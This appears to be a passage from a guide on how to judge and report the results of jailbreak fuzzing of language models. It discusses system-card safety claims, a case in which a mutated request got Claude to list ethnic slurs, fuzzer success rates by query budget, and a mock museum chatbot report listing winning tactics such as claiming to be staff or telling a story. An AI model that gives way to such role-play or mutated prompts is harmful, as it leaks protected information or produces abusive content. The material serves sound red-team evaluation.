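AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's behaviour and risks. Moshood and colleagues studied what the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 claim about self-harm, violence and bias. They found 56 safety claims and judged that outsiders could test 29 of them by sending prompts. Eighteen of the other 27 described internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders couldn't repeat. For claims like these, readers depend on how fully the developer describes the evidence.

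The claims also differ in strength. One is that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts" even without extensive jailbreaks. A successful attack can't refute this claim, because the claim already allows for some compliance. A stronger claim, from the Claude card, is that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues report what they count as a counterexample. They mutated a request for ethnic slurs that Claude had refused, and Claude answered the new version with a list all five times they sent it.

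Anthropic could object that the sentence described results on a question-answering benchmark for bias, which contains no requests for slurs. Both readings are reasonable because the sentence doesn't limit its claim to that benchmark. Adding "on this benchmark" would have prevented the disagreement.

The researchers decided that a refusal was the right behaviour to test for in 11 of the claims. Their prompts covered nine of these, and they found counterexamples to six. They report the other three as "no counterexample observed" rather than verified, and list the two claims for which they had no suitable prompts as "not covered". These labels distinguish a search that found nothing from one that was never run, which the category coverage scores described earlier do not. The total of six is less certain than it looks, because the three people who decided which claims a refusal could test agreed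 only moderately.

### Four claims of rising strength

A fuzzing result can support some claims much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a capped search support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak exists | One success that a person has confirmed, with the prompt, model version and settings | Yes |
| This version resists more than the last under the same test | The same questions, seeds, budget and counting rule, with several runs and a measured judge error for each version | Yes, for that test |
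| The search found no jailbreak within its budget | A full description of the search, and a check that it was working | Yes, for that search |
| The system is safe against a class of attack | A definition of the class, and evidence that applies to every attack in it | Only if the search can try the whole class |

CyberArk's (2024) launch announcement for FuzzyAI said that the tool could "jailbreak every major tested AI model". One confirmed success per model would make this claim true, so it doesn't show which models were hardest to break or how many of their refusals failed. To check it, readers would need a list of the models and versions tested, with one confirmed example for each.

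The Gemma experiment shows that the trained model resisted a 4,000-query TurboFuzzLLM search better than the original did. The gap between 26% and 100% is too wide for a few judging errors to explain. The experiment doesn't show that training made Gemma resistant to template attacks in general, or to questions outside the training data.

A report that a search found no jailbreak should state the query budget in the same sentence. Goel and colleagues also tested both fuzzers on GPT-4o with five times as many queries. GPTFuzzer's success rate rose from 28% at 4,000 queries to 69% at 20,000, so the larger search solved at least 82 of the 144 questions (out of 200) that the smaller one had left unsolved. Against an older version of GPT-4, TurboFuzzLLM solved 80% of the questions with 4,000 queries and needed about 8,000 to solve them all. "No jailbreak found within 4,000 queries" would have been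 true of every unsolved question, but it would have been poor evidence that a longer search would also fail.

An empty result can also come from a broken test. The judge may be missing successes, or the service may have blocked the tester's account and returned an error to every query. A tester can check for this by running the same search against a model with known weaknesses. If the search finds nothing there either, the empty result is not evidence that the model being tested resists jailbreaks.

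A claim that a model is safe against a whole class of attack usually has to rest on evidence other than search. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 7,700 queries completely cover the class "these 77 templates with these 100 questions", but there is no complete list of role-play jailbreaks to test. The museum could still make a strong claim by keeping the hiding places out of the chatbot's instructions and out of every file it can read. Role play could not then extract the locations, though the chatbot might guess one. The evidence for that claim would be an inspection of what the chatbot can read, and a fuzzer could only help to catch a mistake in the inspection.

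### A model report

Suppose the museum fuzzes version 4.1 of its chatbot. A person checks every flagged answer, and the search resumes if the flag was wrong, so that a judging error can't end a search early. The report might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Version 4.1, with the instructions and sampling settings that visitors get |
| Threat model | A visitor with a phone who wants the prize, has no inside knowledge and can send unlimited single messages in English |
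| Questions | The locations of 20 objects, all of which the museum's rules forbid the chatbot to reveal |
| Seeds | 60 templates: 50 from a public collection, copied on 1 June, and 10 written by staff |
| Search | GPTFuzzer's five mutations and tree search, with the harmful question unchanged |
| Budget | Up to 500 queries per question in each run; 25,800 used in total |
| Runs | Three, each starting from 30 seeds drawn at random |
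| Rule for success | The answer gives the correct location precisely enough to find the object |
| Judge error | People confirmed 12 of 40 flagged answers and found no missed jailbreak among 300 unflagged answers to unbroken questions |
| Baseline | Asking each question plainly 1,500 times revealed no location |
| Check on the search | The same setup solved 17 of the 20 questions on last year's version |
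| Grouping rule | By the excuse the prompt gives, fixed before the test |
| Tactics found | Claiming to be staff (7 successes), telling a story (4), claiming that the hunt is over (1) |
| Broken questions | Six: three in every run and three in only one run |
| Unbroken questions | The other 14, each after 1,500 queries |
| Not tested | Conversations, other languages, altered questions |

Of the six questions the fuzzer broke, three broke in only one of the three runs, so a single run would probably have missed some of them. More runs might well break others. The museum should list the 14 unbroken questions individually so that a later tester can continue testing them.

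The check for missed jailbreaks found none in 300 answers, but up to about 1% of answers could still be jailbreaks that the judge missed, which would be around 200 of the 21,000 answers to the unbroken questions. The report should therefore say that the museum *detected* no jailbreak for them. Even if the judge missed nothing, 1,500 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 0.2% per query from such templates, and a busy museum could receive 500 questions about the treasure hunt in a week.

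The report leaves out the successful templates because any child could use them. Goel and colleagues decided to give theirs only to verified researchers. The museum could do the same, and publish the tactics, the counts and enough detail about the search for someone else to run it.

A press officer might summarise the test like this:

> In extensive red teaming, our chatbot withstood 99.95% of more than 25,000 attacks.

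The arithmetic is correct, because only 12 of the 25,800 queries produced a confirmed jailbreak. But the sentence counts every query as a separate attack, although all of them were templates rewritten from the same 60 seeds. It also leaves out that the fuzzer uncovered nearly a third of the hiding places. If the museum raised the query limit and the extra queries failed, the percentage would improve, because every failure would count as another attack withstood.

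An accurate version is longer:

> In three searches of up to 500 queries per question, a template fuzzer got version 4.1 of our chatbot to reveal 6 of 20 hiding places. We detected no jailbreak for the other 14. We tested only single messages in English and did not alter the questions.
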